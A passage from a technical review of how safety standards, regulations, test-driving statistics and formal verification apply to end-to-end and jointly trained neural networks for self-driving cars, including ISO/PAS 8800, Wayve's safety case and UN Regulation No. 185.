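A neural network's architecture consists of layers and the connections between them, but Salay and colleagues argue that the layers are more like a general-purpose machine on which training installs the actual functions. A requirement about pedestrians cannot be allocated to the fourth convolutional layer, because nobody decided that this layer should deal with pedestrians.

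The claim that units disappear is hard to dispute for the 2016 network, whose developers saw no clean break between perception and control. It is only partly true of the jointly trained model UniAD, which has distinct components. A team could test UniAD's detection module on labelled scenes but could not develop it independently, because training adjusts the detector and the planner to suit each other. A supplier also could not build a replacement detector from a written description, because the modules exchange learned vectors that nobody has described. In ISO's terms, UniAD has building blocks and boundaries, but its interfaces have no stated meaning.

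Salay and colleagues support the claim that internal structure is unstable with reasoning rather than an experiment. Training searches for a set of weights that no small change would improve, and a large network has many such sets. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different networks, whose structures may differ greatly even if they behave alike. Pomerleau's work on ALVINN gives the claim some support, since new training images turned its hidden units from filters for whole roads into detectors of single road edges. That change was an orderly response to the data, though, so it doesn't show that structure changes "arbitrarily". UniAD's division of labour is also more stable than the argument implies, because its designers fixed which module detects and which one plans. Retraining can still change how the vectors represent a pedestrian, and a planner trained on the old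 vectors may then misinterpret the new ones.

The conclusion holds for monolithic models but needs qualifying for jointly trained ones. Jointly trained models keep a hierarchy that an assessor can follow, but the assessor can't swap its parts or prove each one correct. A monolithic driver might be very safe, but its developers still couldn't produce the documents that ISO 26262 expects as evidence.

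Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the standard, of which 34 apply to units. They judged that about 40% of those 34 could not apply to a learned component, even assuming that ordinary code still connected the components. Salay and Czarnecki later scored the standard's verification and testing methods, weighting each by how strongly it is recommended. If a component has a specification but people cannot interpret it, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain usable. If people can interpret it but it has no specification, the figures are 50% and 52%. The parts of a monolithic network have no specification and people cannot interpret them, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable.

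Salay and colleagues suggested adapting the standard by requiring techniques according to their purpose. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several things is meant to make code clear, and some other aid to clarity might serve a neural network. They did not extend this leniency to end-to-end systems. Doing so would require a substitute for unit testing that also catches a fault close to its source, before the rest of the system hides it.

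### What the current standards cover

In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) listed what a learned component would add to the documents that the standard requires at each phase, using lane detection as the example. They went further than Salay and colleagues had in one respect, by bringing machine learning in at the first concept for the vehicle instead of confining it to software units, but they excluded end-to-end networks, which steer directly from raw sensor data.

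The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. UL (2024), a safety certification company, expected the third edition to adapt the software part to machine learning. The consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028 and still lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees need to close.

Other documents partly cover this in the meantime. ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, applies wherever safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings through sensors and algorithms. A monolithic driver that fails to detect a pedestrian is clearly within that scope. But when Salay and Czarnecki examined the draft in 2018, they found that it addressed such limitations in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but not in software development. It would still leave the last rows of the table above empty.

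The newest of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in December 2024 to extend both standards to AI. According to its introduction, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) applies to any AI method and any vehicle function, so it does not exclude end-to-end models. The introduction also says that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so each developer must construct an assurance argument for its own project. ISO's catalogue page adds that the document focuses on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks (ISO, 2024). An informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks. Salay and colleagues allowed that an analyst might extract such units from an end-to-end model,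 but objected that retraining could change them.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates that specification's requirements and applies them to an example. Developers must allocate safety requirements to AI components, test those that "can be tested stand-alone", and then combine the components into the full system, verifying the result at each step. A developer of a monolithic model could comply by declaring the entire driver to be one component. Testing the component would then be the same as testing the system, and there would be nothing to combine. Salay and colleagues warned of this in 2017. They noted that ISO 26262 guards against it by limiting the size of components and requiring each to have a coherent purpose, but that such rules are difficult to apply to something as opaque as a neural network.

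Hawkins's example is a traffic sign detector. He starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the detector correctly find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path. Another requirement limits the error in the sign's position to 1.2 metres. Neither can apply to a model that outputs only a trajectory, because its output contains no sign detections or positions. The nearest equivalent would be a requirement that the car stop at the line.

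UL 4600, an American standard published in April 2020 for autonomous products, lists the topics that a safety case must address, according to Radlak and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard prescribes no technology and sets no pass/fail criteria. A company with a monolithic model can therefore follow UL 4600, but it has to find its own substitute for component requirements.

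### Moving requirements to the training data

Engineers can still test the safety goal on the finished car, for example by checking whether it stops for a pedestrian, and type-approval tests also work at this level. Requirements once placed on components can also move to the training data, because developers still control it directly.

Hawkins gives an example of a data requirement: the sign detector's data must include every viable combination of six conditions, such as rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Each condition has three or four grades, so there are up to 1,728 combinations. The collected data had too few images of heavy rain, so the developers generated artificial ones. They also removed German signs that do not occur on British roads.

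A developer of a monolithic model could use the same method, but would first have to know what is in the recordings. Footage labelled only with the driver's actions doesn't identify pedestrians, so somebody has to add those labels before anyone can count the crossings with pedestrians in heavy rain. The category "pedestrian" is then part of the training set's description but not of the car's software. The labels can show that the training set contains enough examples, but not that the network learned from them. Hawkins fills that gap by testing the finished detector on separate images that other people collected, but a monolithic model has no separate detector to test.

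*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to find such requirements. It builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts diagram what controls what, then ask when each control action would be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. The usual diagram for a learned driver shows the network as a single box. *UniSTPA* divides the network into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction with planning. It also adds the stages of development to the diagram, so that a developer's choice of training scenes counts as a control action. The paper restricts the method to end-to-end models that keep such modules.

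Kou and colleagues use a motorway driving system as their example. One hazard they consider is that the car does not keep a safe distance from other road users. A control action that could lead to this hazard is training that leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles, such as debris or lost cargo. They give three possible causes: too few examples in the data, poor labelling of small objects, and a network design that is bad at extracting the features of small objects. From these they derive two requirements. Developers should build a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard and improve the network so that it extracts features at several scales.

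A team could follow both of these sensible instructions exactly and still produce a car that drives into a plank. The requirements do not specify how small an obstacle the car must detect, from how far away, or how often it may fail. By contrast, if perception met the range requirement for the crossing, the car had enough room to stop under the stated assumptions about speed and braking. Kou and colleagues could add the missing numbers for a perception module with a defined output, but a monolithic model would have no such output to compare them with.

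Much of the analysis would still be useful for a monolithic model. Only three of the paper's 14 unsafe control actions name a module inside the network. The others include leaving tunnel entrances out of the training scenes, allowing the system to operate in unsuitable conditions, and rewarding smooth cruising at the expense of safety where lanes merge. These mistakes are possible with any learned driver, and a list of them is valuable before training begins. Kou and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their method decomposes the black box. Engineers had already built the modules in their diagram. The paper reports no measurements on a trained network and leaves measurable safety indices and formal guarantees to future work.

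### A safety case for Wayve's driver

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to argue that a single-network driver is safe. It covers Wayve's AV2.0 system, and a Wayve engineer is one of its co-authors. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. The writer of the safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, aiming for the smaller claims together to logically imply the larger one. The writer also records *defeaters*, reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong.

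The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. This substitution is valid if "correct" means that meeting the requirements makes the vehicle acceptably safe, because the two claims together then imply the top claim.

Below that level, they divide the argument by stages of work instead of by parts of the car. There are three phases (writing requirements, testing, and operation after release), which comprise 15 steps between them. For each step they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are appropriate, and whether someone has checked the evidence for each. This gives at least 150 smaller arguments, and they print three groups of them:

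| Part of the case | Example of a claim | Evidence | Check on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials for writing requirements | The documents for gathering requirements are appropriate | Written requirements for the operational design domain and for behaviour | A review report |
| People who test | The staff who plan the tests are appropriate | Résumés of the test manager, project manager and quality lead | A report on their qualifications |
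| Methods after release | The technique for monitoring the cars is appropriate | Documents that describe the technique | An audit against two standards |

Even if every claim in these three groups is true, and the company has qualified testers, well-kept documents and audited procedures, its network may still fail to brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat. The claims make it more likely that the company would notice a failure, but they do not imply that the vehicle meets its requirements, let alone that it is safe. Inferring the top claim from them is a matter of judgement.

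The full case may contain more than this. Chen and colleagues count test results among the "materials", so evidence of how the car performs would belong in the materials for the testing phase, which they do not print. Even with excellent test results, the argument would depend on the side claim that the requirements are complete. In the printed tables, the support for that claim is that reviewers have read and approved the requirements, which is weak support for the hardest claim in the case. The tables also list no defeaters, although "a review can overlook a missing requirement" would be an obvious one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence, and they plan to develop quantitative ones.

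Car safety already relies partly on evidence about process. Salay and Czarnecki describe ISO 26262 as resting on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. But the standard combines this with a traceable path from each hazard to the unit that deals with it and the tests that unit passed. The printed parts of the Wayve case contain only evidence about process.

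### Retraining and old evidence

Driving software changes often, so a developer needs to know which safety evidence is still valid after an update. In a modular stack, an engineer who changes the tracker to store objects' past positions must retest the tracker and its effect on the planner. The detector's test results still hold because the detector has not changed.

The corresponding fix for a monolithic model is to add recordings of people pushing bicycles and retrain it. Retraining can alter any of the network's weights, including those that affect how it responds to red lights or wheelchair users, so all earlier test results come from a network that is no longer in the car. Salay and colleagues concluded that this instability makes it difficult to reuse parts of a previous safety assessment. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section that covers retraining and the renewed validation and approval that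 follow. Chen and colleagues likewise include re-verification and an updated safety case in their steps for managing changes. They also suggest functional decomposition as a way to assess what a change will affect, but it is unclear how to apply this to a network without separate functions.

Some of the earlier work carries over. The test scenarios, pass criteria and data requirements refer to roads and traffic, so they remain valid whatever the weights are. Results from the old network may also offer some guidance if the new one behaves similarly. Salay and colleagues accept that networks with very different structures can behave alike, so findings about behaviour are more durable than findings about internal structure. However, two networks can behave alike in nearly every recorded scene and differ in a rare one where the error is fatal, so a developer would still have to rerun the critical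 tests.

Developers of a jointly trained model can also freeze the weights of the perception modules and retrain only the planner, so that whatever they have established about perception remains true. But perception then can't adapt to the planner during that round of training, and that adaptation was the reason for training them together.

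## How much can be shown by testing the whole vehicle?

A developer with no components to test can still test the finished car. Such tests give the most direct evidence available, because every component requirement was meant to stop the car from hitting people. But serious crashes are so rare that a developer must drive an enormous distance to estimate how often they happen.

### The arithmetic of test driving

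Engineers often take as their target one fatal crash per 662 million km, a figure for human drivers on German motorways. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car does better. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a car that exactly matches the human rate has a probability of e^(−d/662 million) of driving d kilometres without one. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

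d ≥ 662 million × ln 20 ≈ 1.98 billion km

Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, a test without any crashes must always cover about three times the target distance.

Many good cars would fail this test. One that was twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 fatal crashes over 2 billion km. A developer can allow for some crashes, but the test then gets longer:

| Fatal crashes during the test | Distance needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car twice as safe as humans does this well |
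|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 billion km | 22% |
| 1 or fewer | 3.1 billion km | 31% |
| 4 or fewer | 6.1 billion km | 52% |
| 5 or fewer | 7.0 billion km | 57% |

A larger figure, 6.62 billion km, is widely quoted. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) write in *Connected Dependability Cage* that validating highway driving may take upwards of that distance, but they don't give the assumptions behind it. The figure is ten times the motorway target. It assumes that the car is twice as safe as human drivers and that the developer accepts about a 50% chance of failing to prove it. Over that distance, human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average and the car five, which is about the smallest difference that a test at 95% confidence can distinguish from luck. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would need a much shorter test, and would pass the 2-billion-kilometre test about three times in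 four.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are 322 million km, or about a sixth of the shortest distance in the table. Its cars also drive mainly in cities, so the motorway rate is the wrong comparison. Less serious crashes are easier to measure, because showing a rate below one per million kilometres takes only 3 million km. But a developer can use them to draw conclusions about fatal crashes only by assuming that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same as for human drivers. A learned driver might almost never have a minor crash and still fail badly in a rare scene.

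The calculation also assumes that the same software drives every kilometre, which is no longer true after an update. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, a UN working document treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. On a strict reading, the count of kilometres then restarts from zero. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version then covers about 48 million km. Even if a version has no fatal crashes, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that its fatal crash rate is below one per 16 million km, about 40 times the target rate.

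Counting kilometres driven before an update towards the new version assumes that the update made nothing worse, which is part of what the test was meant to establish. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a different use of mileage. The company applies twelve readiness criteria before each safety-relevant update, and afterwards checks its predictions against data from the road.

### Multiplying small probabilities

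Component tests can reduce the test distance needed if several things must go wrong together before anyone gets hurt. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), by two researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, uses this to argue against end-to-end driving. It starts with the problem above. If a system is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of examples, far fewer than 1/(2ε) examples can't show whether it fails at rate ε or 2ε, because most likely no failure will appear in either case. An end-to-end system can't avoid the need for so many examples.

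In a modular system, a crash with another vehicle might require both that the vehicle is in a dangerous position and that the detector misses it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed that the detector is no more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than any other. The probability of a crash is then at most the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous position times the detector's overall miss rate. Dangerous positions and missed vehicles are both much more common than crashes, so engineers can measure how often they occur with far less data.

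They generalised this to T failures that must all coincide. If earlier failures make each one at most c times as likely as it would otherwise be, then:

P(all T failures) ≤ c^T × P(failure 1) × … × P(failure T)

In their example, three failures each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, 16 million examples without any of the three failures would establish this bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

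The size of this saving depends on c. Suppose a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and that an accident requires both to miss. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in thick fog and that half of each detector's misses occur there. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian about once in 40,000 encounters, which is 25 times as often. Neither detector's miss rate has changed, so testing each one separately would not reveal this increase.

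Testing the two detectors separately saves no data if engineers also have to measure the dependence between them. To confirm that the lidar misses at most 1.1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera has missed, they need about 2,700 camera misses with no lidar misses among them. Collecting that many takes 2.7 million encounters, the same number needed to test the detectors together. Engineers therefore have to justify independence from the design instead, for example by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles. If they have identified fog as a possible shared weakness, they can also test both detectors in fog and recover much of the saving. A shared weakness that nobody has identified remains in the system and makes the calculated risk too low.

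The assumption about dangerous vehicles has a similar weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defended it by arguing that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easy to detect, and that unusual ones are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. An overturned lorry is an exception, because it is rare in any dataset and usually lies in the road.

Their bound for the whole system also contains a term for crashes that happen although every module worked. They compared these to a burst tyre and assumed they were negligible. But the term also includes crashes in which the planner receives a correct object list and misjudges a pedestrian because the list has no field for gestures. Only tests of the whole vehicle can measure this term, and they again need on the order of 1/ε examples. Component tests therefore reduce the mileage needed only for dangers that engineers have identified and assigned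 to a module. They can't reduce it for a monolithic model, which has no output in which to count missed vehicles.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also expected that training an end-to-end system would take several orders of magnitude more examples than validating one. End-to-end training has worked better than they expected, at least for building capable driving systems, and Tesla and Waymo both use it in cars on public roads. Mileage can't yet establish whether any such system fails as rarely as the two researchers required.

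Later theory on models that compute in repeated steps gives mixed support, though it does not address driving. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the final answer takes no examples, although learning the individual step takes many. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data include the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps. Without them, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The advantage of labelled intermediate steps therefore depends on the problem, and in this setting it is much smaller than the exponential gap claimed in 2016. The argument about validation is stronger because it relies only on counting.

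### Scenario tests, simulation and fleet data

Developers can also divide the risk by situation, even for a monolithic model. In the earlier example, a car had to brake hard for a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours, and its developers accepted one collision in 10 million hours. Confirming that rate in ordinary driving would take 30 million hours without a collision. Testing only these encounters would take 30,000 of them without a collision, provided that they are as varied as real ones and that the estimate of one per 1,000 hours is right.

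The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, sets out many such scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h must also avoid hitting a person who steps into its lane at least 1.41 seconds (about 20 metres) ahead, if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The car covers another 10 metres in those 0.72 seconds, so the system has about 30 metres from first sight. This is close to the 27 metres derived earlier for perception, but the regulation does not divide the distance among seeing, deciding and braking.

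On a test track, 30,000 runs are not feasible. A hundred successful runs with one dummy show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails less than 3% of the time in that arrangement. They don't cover other clothing, other light or a second pedestrian. A pass also reveals little about how wide the safety margin was. The log of a modular car might show that it detected the dummy at 60 metres, or at 28 after losing it twice. The second result would worry an engineer even if the car stopped in both cases. With a monolithic model, the engineer can see where the car began to brake, but not whether it was responding to the dummy or to the rig pulling it.

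Developers can run far more variations in simulation, and Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. They can replay recorded drives in open loop or run *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. A small steering error can then grow into a large one, as it would on the road. Waymo considers replay insufficient because it lacks this feedback.

A monolithic model is harder to test well in simulation than a modular planner. Engineers can feed a modular planner simulated object lists, but a monolithic model needs simulated camera images, and it may respond differently to a rendered coat than to a real one. The European Commission's rules require manufacturers to justify how closely their simulations match reality, and do not allow approval on simulation alone. Even with perfect images, the tests would omit scenes that nobody thought to simulate. Engineers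 also need data from real traffic to estimate how often each simulated scene occurs.

Fleet data come from real traffic and include scenes that nobody planned. But developers can collect them only once the cars are on public roads, and the worst events are still too rare to count. If a human supervises the car, their interventions prevent some crashes, so the developer has to estimate what would have happened without them. Waymo argues that no amount of simulated or supervised driving replaces driverless miles, because humans and simulations can mask the difficulty of unfamiliar situations. The argument is sound, although it favours the company with the most driverless miles.

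### What the European rules require

Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. A separate EU scheme for vehicles built in small series limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year until *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated parking.

The 2022 regulation suggests a non-binding target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h, to demonstrate this through test driving alone. The regulation instead combines scenario tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of its safety concept, and reporting from cars in service.

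Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that these tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. He also argues that relying on road tests and monitoring after sale removes the boundary between testing and deployment, and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about safety. The mileage arithmetic supports that conclusion, since no manufacturer can drive 2 billion km before its first sale. Evidence about components could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because component tests would not anticipate every crash.

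His description fits the pass/fail criteria, but the regulation does look inside the vehicle in places:

- The manufacturer must supply a diagram that includes "perception and objects/events detection", with the function of each unit and the signals between them.
- The manufacturer must list every sensed variable and describe how it affects the system's behaviour.
- The authority must check scenarios that are critical for detecting and responding to objects, such as an object that is hard to detect.
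- The manufacturer must demonstrate that perception is adequately robust to sensor faults and bad weather.
- The authority must simulate a fault in individual units and check how the system reacts.

The regulation requires evidence about perception, but its performance requirements and tests set no detection range, miss rate or position error and do not require an object list. A manufacturer with a monolithic model could describe the system as a single block from cameras to trajectory, name the camera images as the sensed variables, and demonstrate robustness by showing that the car still stops in heavy rain. The authority would have to judge whether to accept such a thin description.

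The required records of crashes and emergency manoeuvres also contain little detail. They include the time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event, but no object classes or predicted paths. For the Tempe crash, such records would have given the time and place of the collision. Unless the manufacturer had stored more, investigators could not have seen that the software kept reclassifying the woman and discarding her past positions.

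### The UN regulation in December 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations of their kind. The main text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in December. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the type-approval agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

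A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries under a separate agreement, including the United States. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft regulation relies on a safety case, sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology.

UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), published by the suppliers' association CLEPA, calls the framework strictly technology-neutral. None of these accounts mentions a separate requirement for perception. Under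 this approach, a manufacturer whose safety case depends on detecting pedestrians at 27 metres would have to support that claim, while one with a monolithic model could argue from the behaviour of the whole car.

What counts as enough evidence is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance for manufacturers and authorities on evidence, which UN experts were due to consider in September. An October work list for the next phase, also on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes testing safety cases and generating evidence among the items that need more work. Final drafts of the resulting amendments are due by January 2029.

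## What can be proved about a network that turns camera images into steering?

A car that keeps its lane during test drives in clear weather and thick fog may still leave it in thin fog, and developers cannot test every density in between. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs because it works from the network's weights rather than from trial runs. The calculation is now practical for small camera-to-steering networks, but it is harder to specify which images the proof should cover.

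### The images in which a road bends right

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, give a simple example of a requirement. Whenever the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left. If left is negative, as in NVIDIA's 2016 network, this becomes:

steering(x) ≥ −c for every image x in R

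Here c is the threshold for "strongly", and R is the set of images that show a strong right-hand bend. The output condition is a single inequality on one number, so a computer can check it.

Nobody can write R in a similar form. The network receives an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, 39,600 for a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, and R would have to be a set of constraints on those numbers. A right-hand bend can be dark asphalt between pale verges or a pale road between dark hedges, so the same pixel may be bright in one image and dark in another. Cheng and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe such a condition over pixels. In a modular stack, the perception module can output the lane's curvature as a number, and a requirement on the planner can refer to it.

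A verifier could also ignore the condition and consider every combination of pixel values. Cheng and colleagues report that this always produces violations, but experts reject the images that cause them because they are too unlike camera images. Some have no texture, for example. The team proposed learning the condition from the network's inner layers, while other researchers have tried to define a realistic set of images directly.

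### Why small pixel changes are a poor substitute

Most proofs about image networks start from a single recorded image. The verifier considers every image whose pixels each differ from the recorded ones by at most a small amount ε (a ball of radius ε), and tries to prove that the output barely changes. A person can label the recorded image as a right-hand bend, so nobody has to define R. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a proof with ε = 0.01 is useful against sensor noise.

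Changes on a real road are rarely small in this sense. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a white lane line moves onto pixels that showed dark asphalt, and their brightness jumps by far more than 0.01. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle could alter every pixel.

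Enlarging the ball doesn't help. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, because no brightness is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. For the proof to succeed, the network would have to steer on that picture almost as it does in a left-hand bend and also almost as it does in a right-hand bend, so the proof must fail for any network that steers properly. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) likewise point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball that includes the night-time version of a scene also includes images that no camera can form.

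### How bound propagation works

Given a sensible set of images, *bound propagation* computes a range that contains the network's output for every image in the set. It starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

A network with one input and two neurons shows the difficulty. Let s be a fog setting between 0 and 1, and let the steering output be the sum of a = max(0, 2s − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − s). As s goes from 0 to 1, a rises from 0 to 1 and b falls from 1 to 0. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, so it adds the two highest values and gets an upper bound of 2, although a and b never reach 1 at the same setting.

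CROWN, a widely used algorithm, encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead. In the example, a never exceeds s and b equals 1 − s, so the sum never exceeds 1. Cutting the input range into pieces and treating each one separately tightens both methods:

| Method | Computed range of the steering output |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.5 to 1 |
| Lowest and highest values, whole range of s | 0 to 2 |
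| Lowest and highest values, 16 pieces | 0.44 to 1.06 |
| CROWN, whole range of s | 0 to 1 |
| CROWN, two pieces | 0.5 to 1 |

The computed range can be too wide but never too narrow. If it lies within the safe limits, the property holds for every input in the set. If it doesn't, either the network can exceed the limits or the range is too wide, and the verifier has to split the set into smaller parts to find out which. The method needs the network's weights, so an approval authority could repeat the calculation only if the manufacturer supplied them.

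### Camera models from geometry

One way to define a realistic set of images is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. The system then forms a loop:

vehicle state → image → steering or braking → next vehicle state

A state is a short list of numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. Engineers can write the requirement about states, for example that the distance never reaches zero, and use a camera model to relate states to pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues had judged a full proof about their taxiing airplane infeasible, partly because nobody could write a precise model of its camera. For simple scenes, engineers can derive such a model from geometry.

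In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) computed upper and lower limits on each pixel's brightness as a camera turns or shifts through a given range, and passed these limits to a verifier. Their method applies to flat surfaces, such as traffic signs and road markings, and uses a homography, a formula that gives the new position of every point on a flat surface when the camera moves. The input set then has a physical meaning, such as "this sign, seen with the camera turned by up to 5 degrees", which an engineer can compare with the tolerances of a camera mount.

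Durand and colleagues tested networks that classify images rather than steer. For networks that classify traffic signs, the verifier certified none of the images against a camera turn of up to 5 degrees about any axis or a shift of up to 1 metre in any direction. For a network that reports whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. A missing certificate doesn't always mean that the movement changes the network's answer, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign cases. Still, these networks had little provable tolerance for movements that any camera on a vehicle will experience.

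Estornell and colleagues extended the analysis from single images to a complete control loop. They split a scene into objects and gave each one a rule for how it rotates or shifts as the state changes. Their hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms in which the first rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the end of the first. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the method computes limits on the brightness of each pixel the arm might cover. It then layers the objects into a full image and propagates the result through the controller and the laws of motion. The output is a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach next.

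The method produced useful sets several time steps ahead for Acrobot, a swinging pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. Bounding the images at 100 by 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds. The sets grew looser with every step because each one started from the previous overestimate. Higher-resolution images also tended to give looser results.

These guarantees are exact for the simulated scenes because the programs that draw them rotate and shift fixed shapes. But on a real street, a pedestrian walking towards a crossing changes shape at every step, and clothing, shadows and passing cars also change the pixels. Estornell and colleagues accept that their method needs scenes that divide into objects and that real-world use would require further guarantees.

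*Abstract Rendering* (2025) allows richer scenes. It uses three-dimensional models learned from photographs and stored as many small coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats. For a given range of camera positions, it bounds every image the camera could record within the model. An engineer can then prove, for instance, that no object comes into view as the camera pans through some angle. The proof applies only to the model of the street, which may omit a thin pole or a person who was not in the photographs.

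### Camera models that are themselves networks

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) argues that geometric camera models do not suit complex scenes, and uses a neural network to generate the images instead. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this approach for a taxiing airplane. Its generator takes the airplane's position and heading, plus two other numbers that vary the image, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. Together, the generator and controller form one network with only four inputs, few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

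The resulting guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The 2021 paper therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. A large distance means that the proof omits that view, but small distances do not show that the generator can produce views missing from the training images.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a generator to a requirement much like the one about bends. They trained a network to compress driving images into a few numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. They marked out regions of this compressed space and tried to prove that every image rebuilt from the "left turn" region makes the controller steer left. This gives the verifier a manageable set of inputs. But they labelled the regions by the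 steering action recorded with each image, not by the shape of the road. Any proof therefore covers images resembling those in which the recorded driver steered left, including any in which the driver was wrong to do so.

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the extra inputs that earlier generators used to vary the picture. These inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what range of them corresponds to real conditions, and a wide range makes the computed sets very large. The new generator produces exactly one image for each state. They also trained it so that the controller acts on a generated image as it would on the original. This makes the generator accurate in the details that affect that controller, but a developer who retrains the controller may also have to retrain the generator.

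They tested the method on the cart with its pole, a pendulum, and a car that must climb a hill. To connect the results with the original system, they ran it and the model from the same starting points and measured how far their paths diverged. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these gaps into a margin, which they added to the computed sets. The enlarged sets contain the original system's path with a chosen probability if new starting points come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

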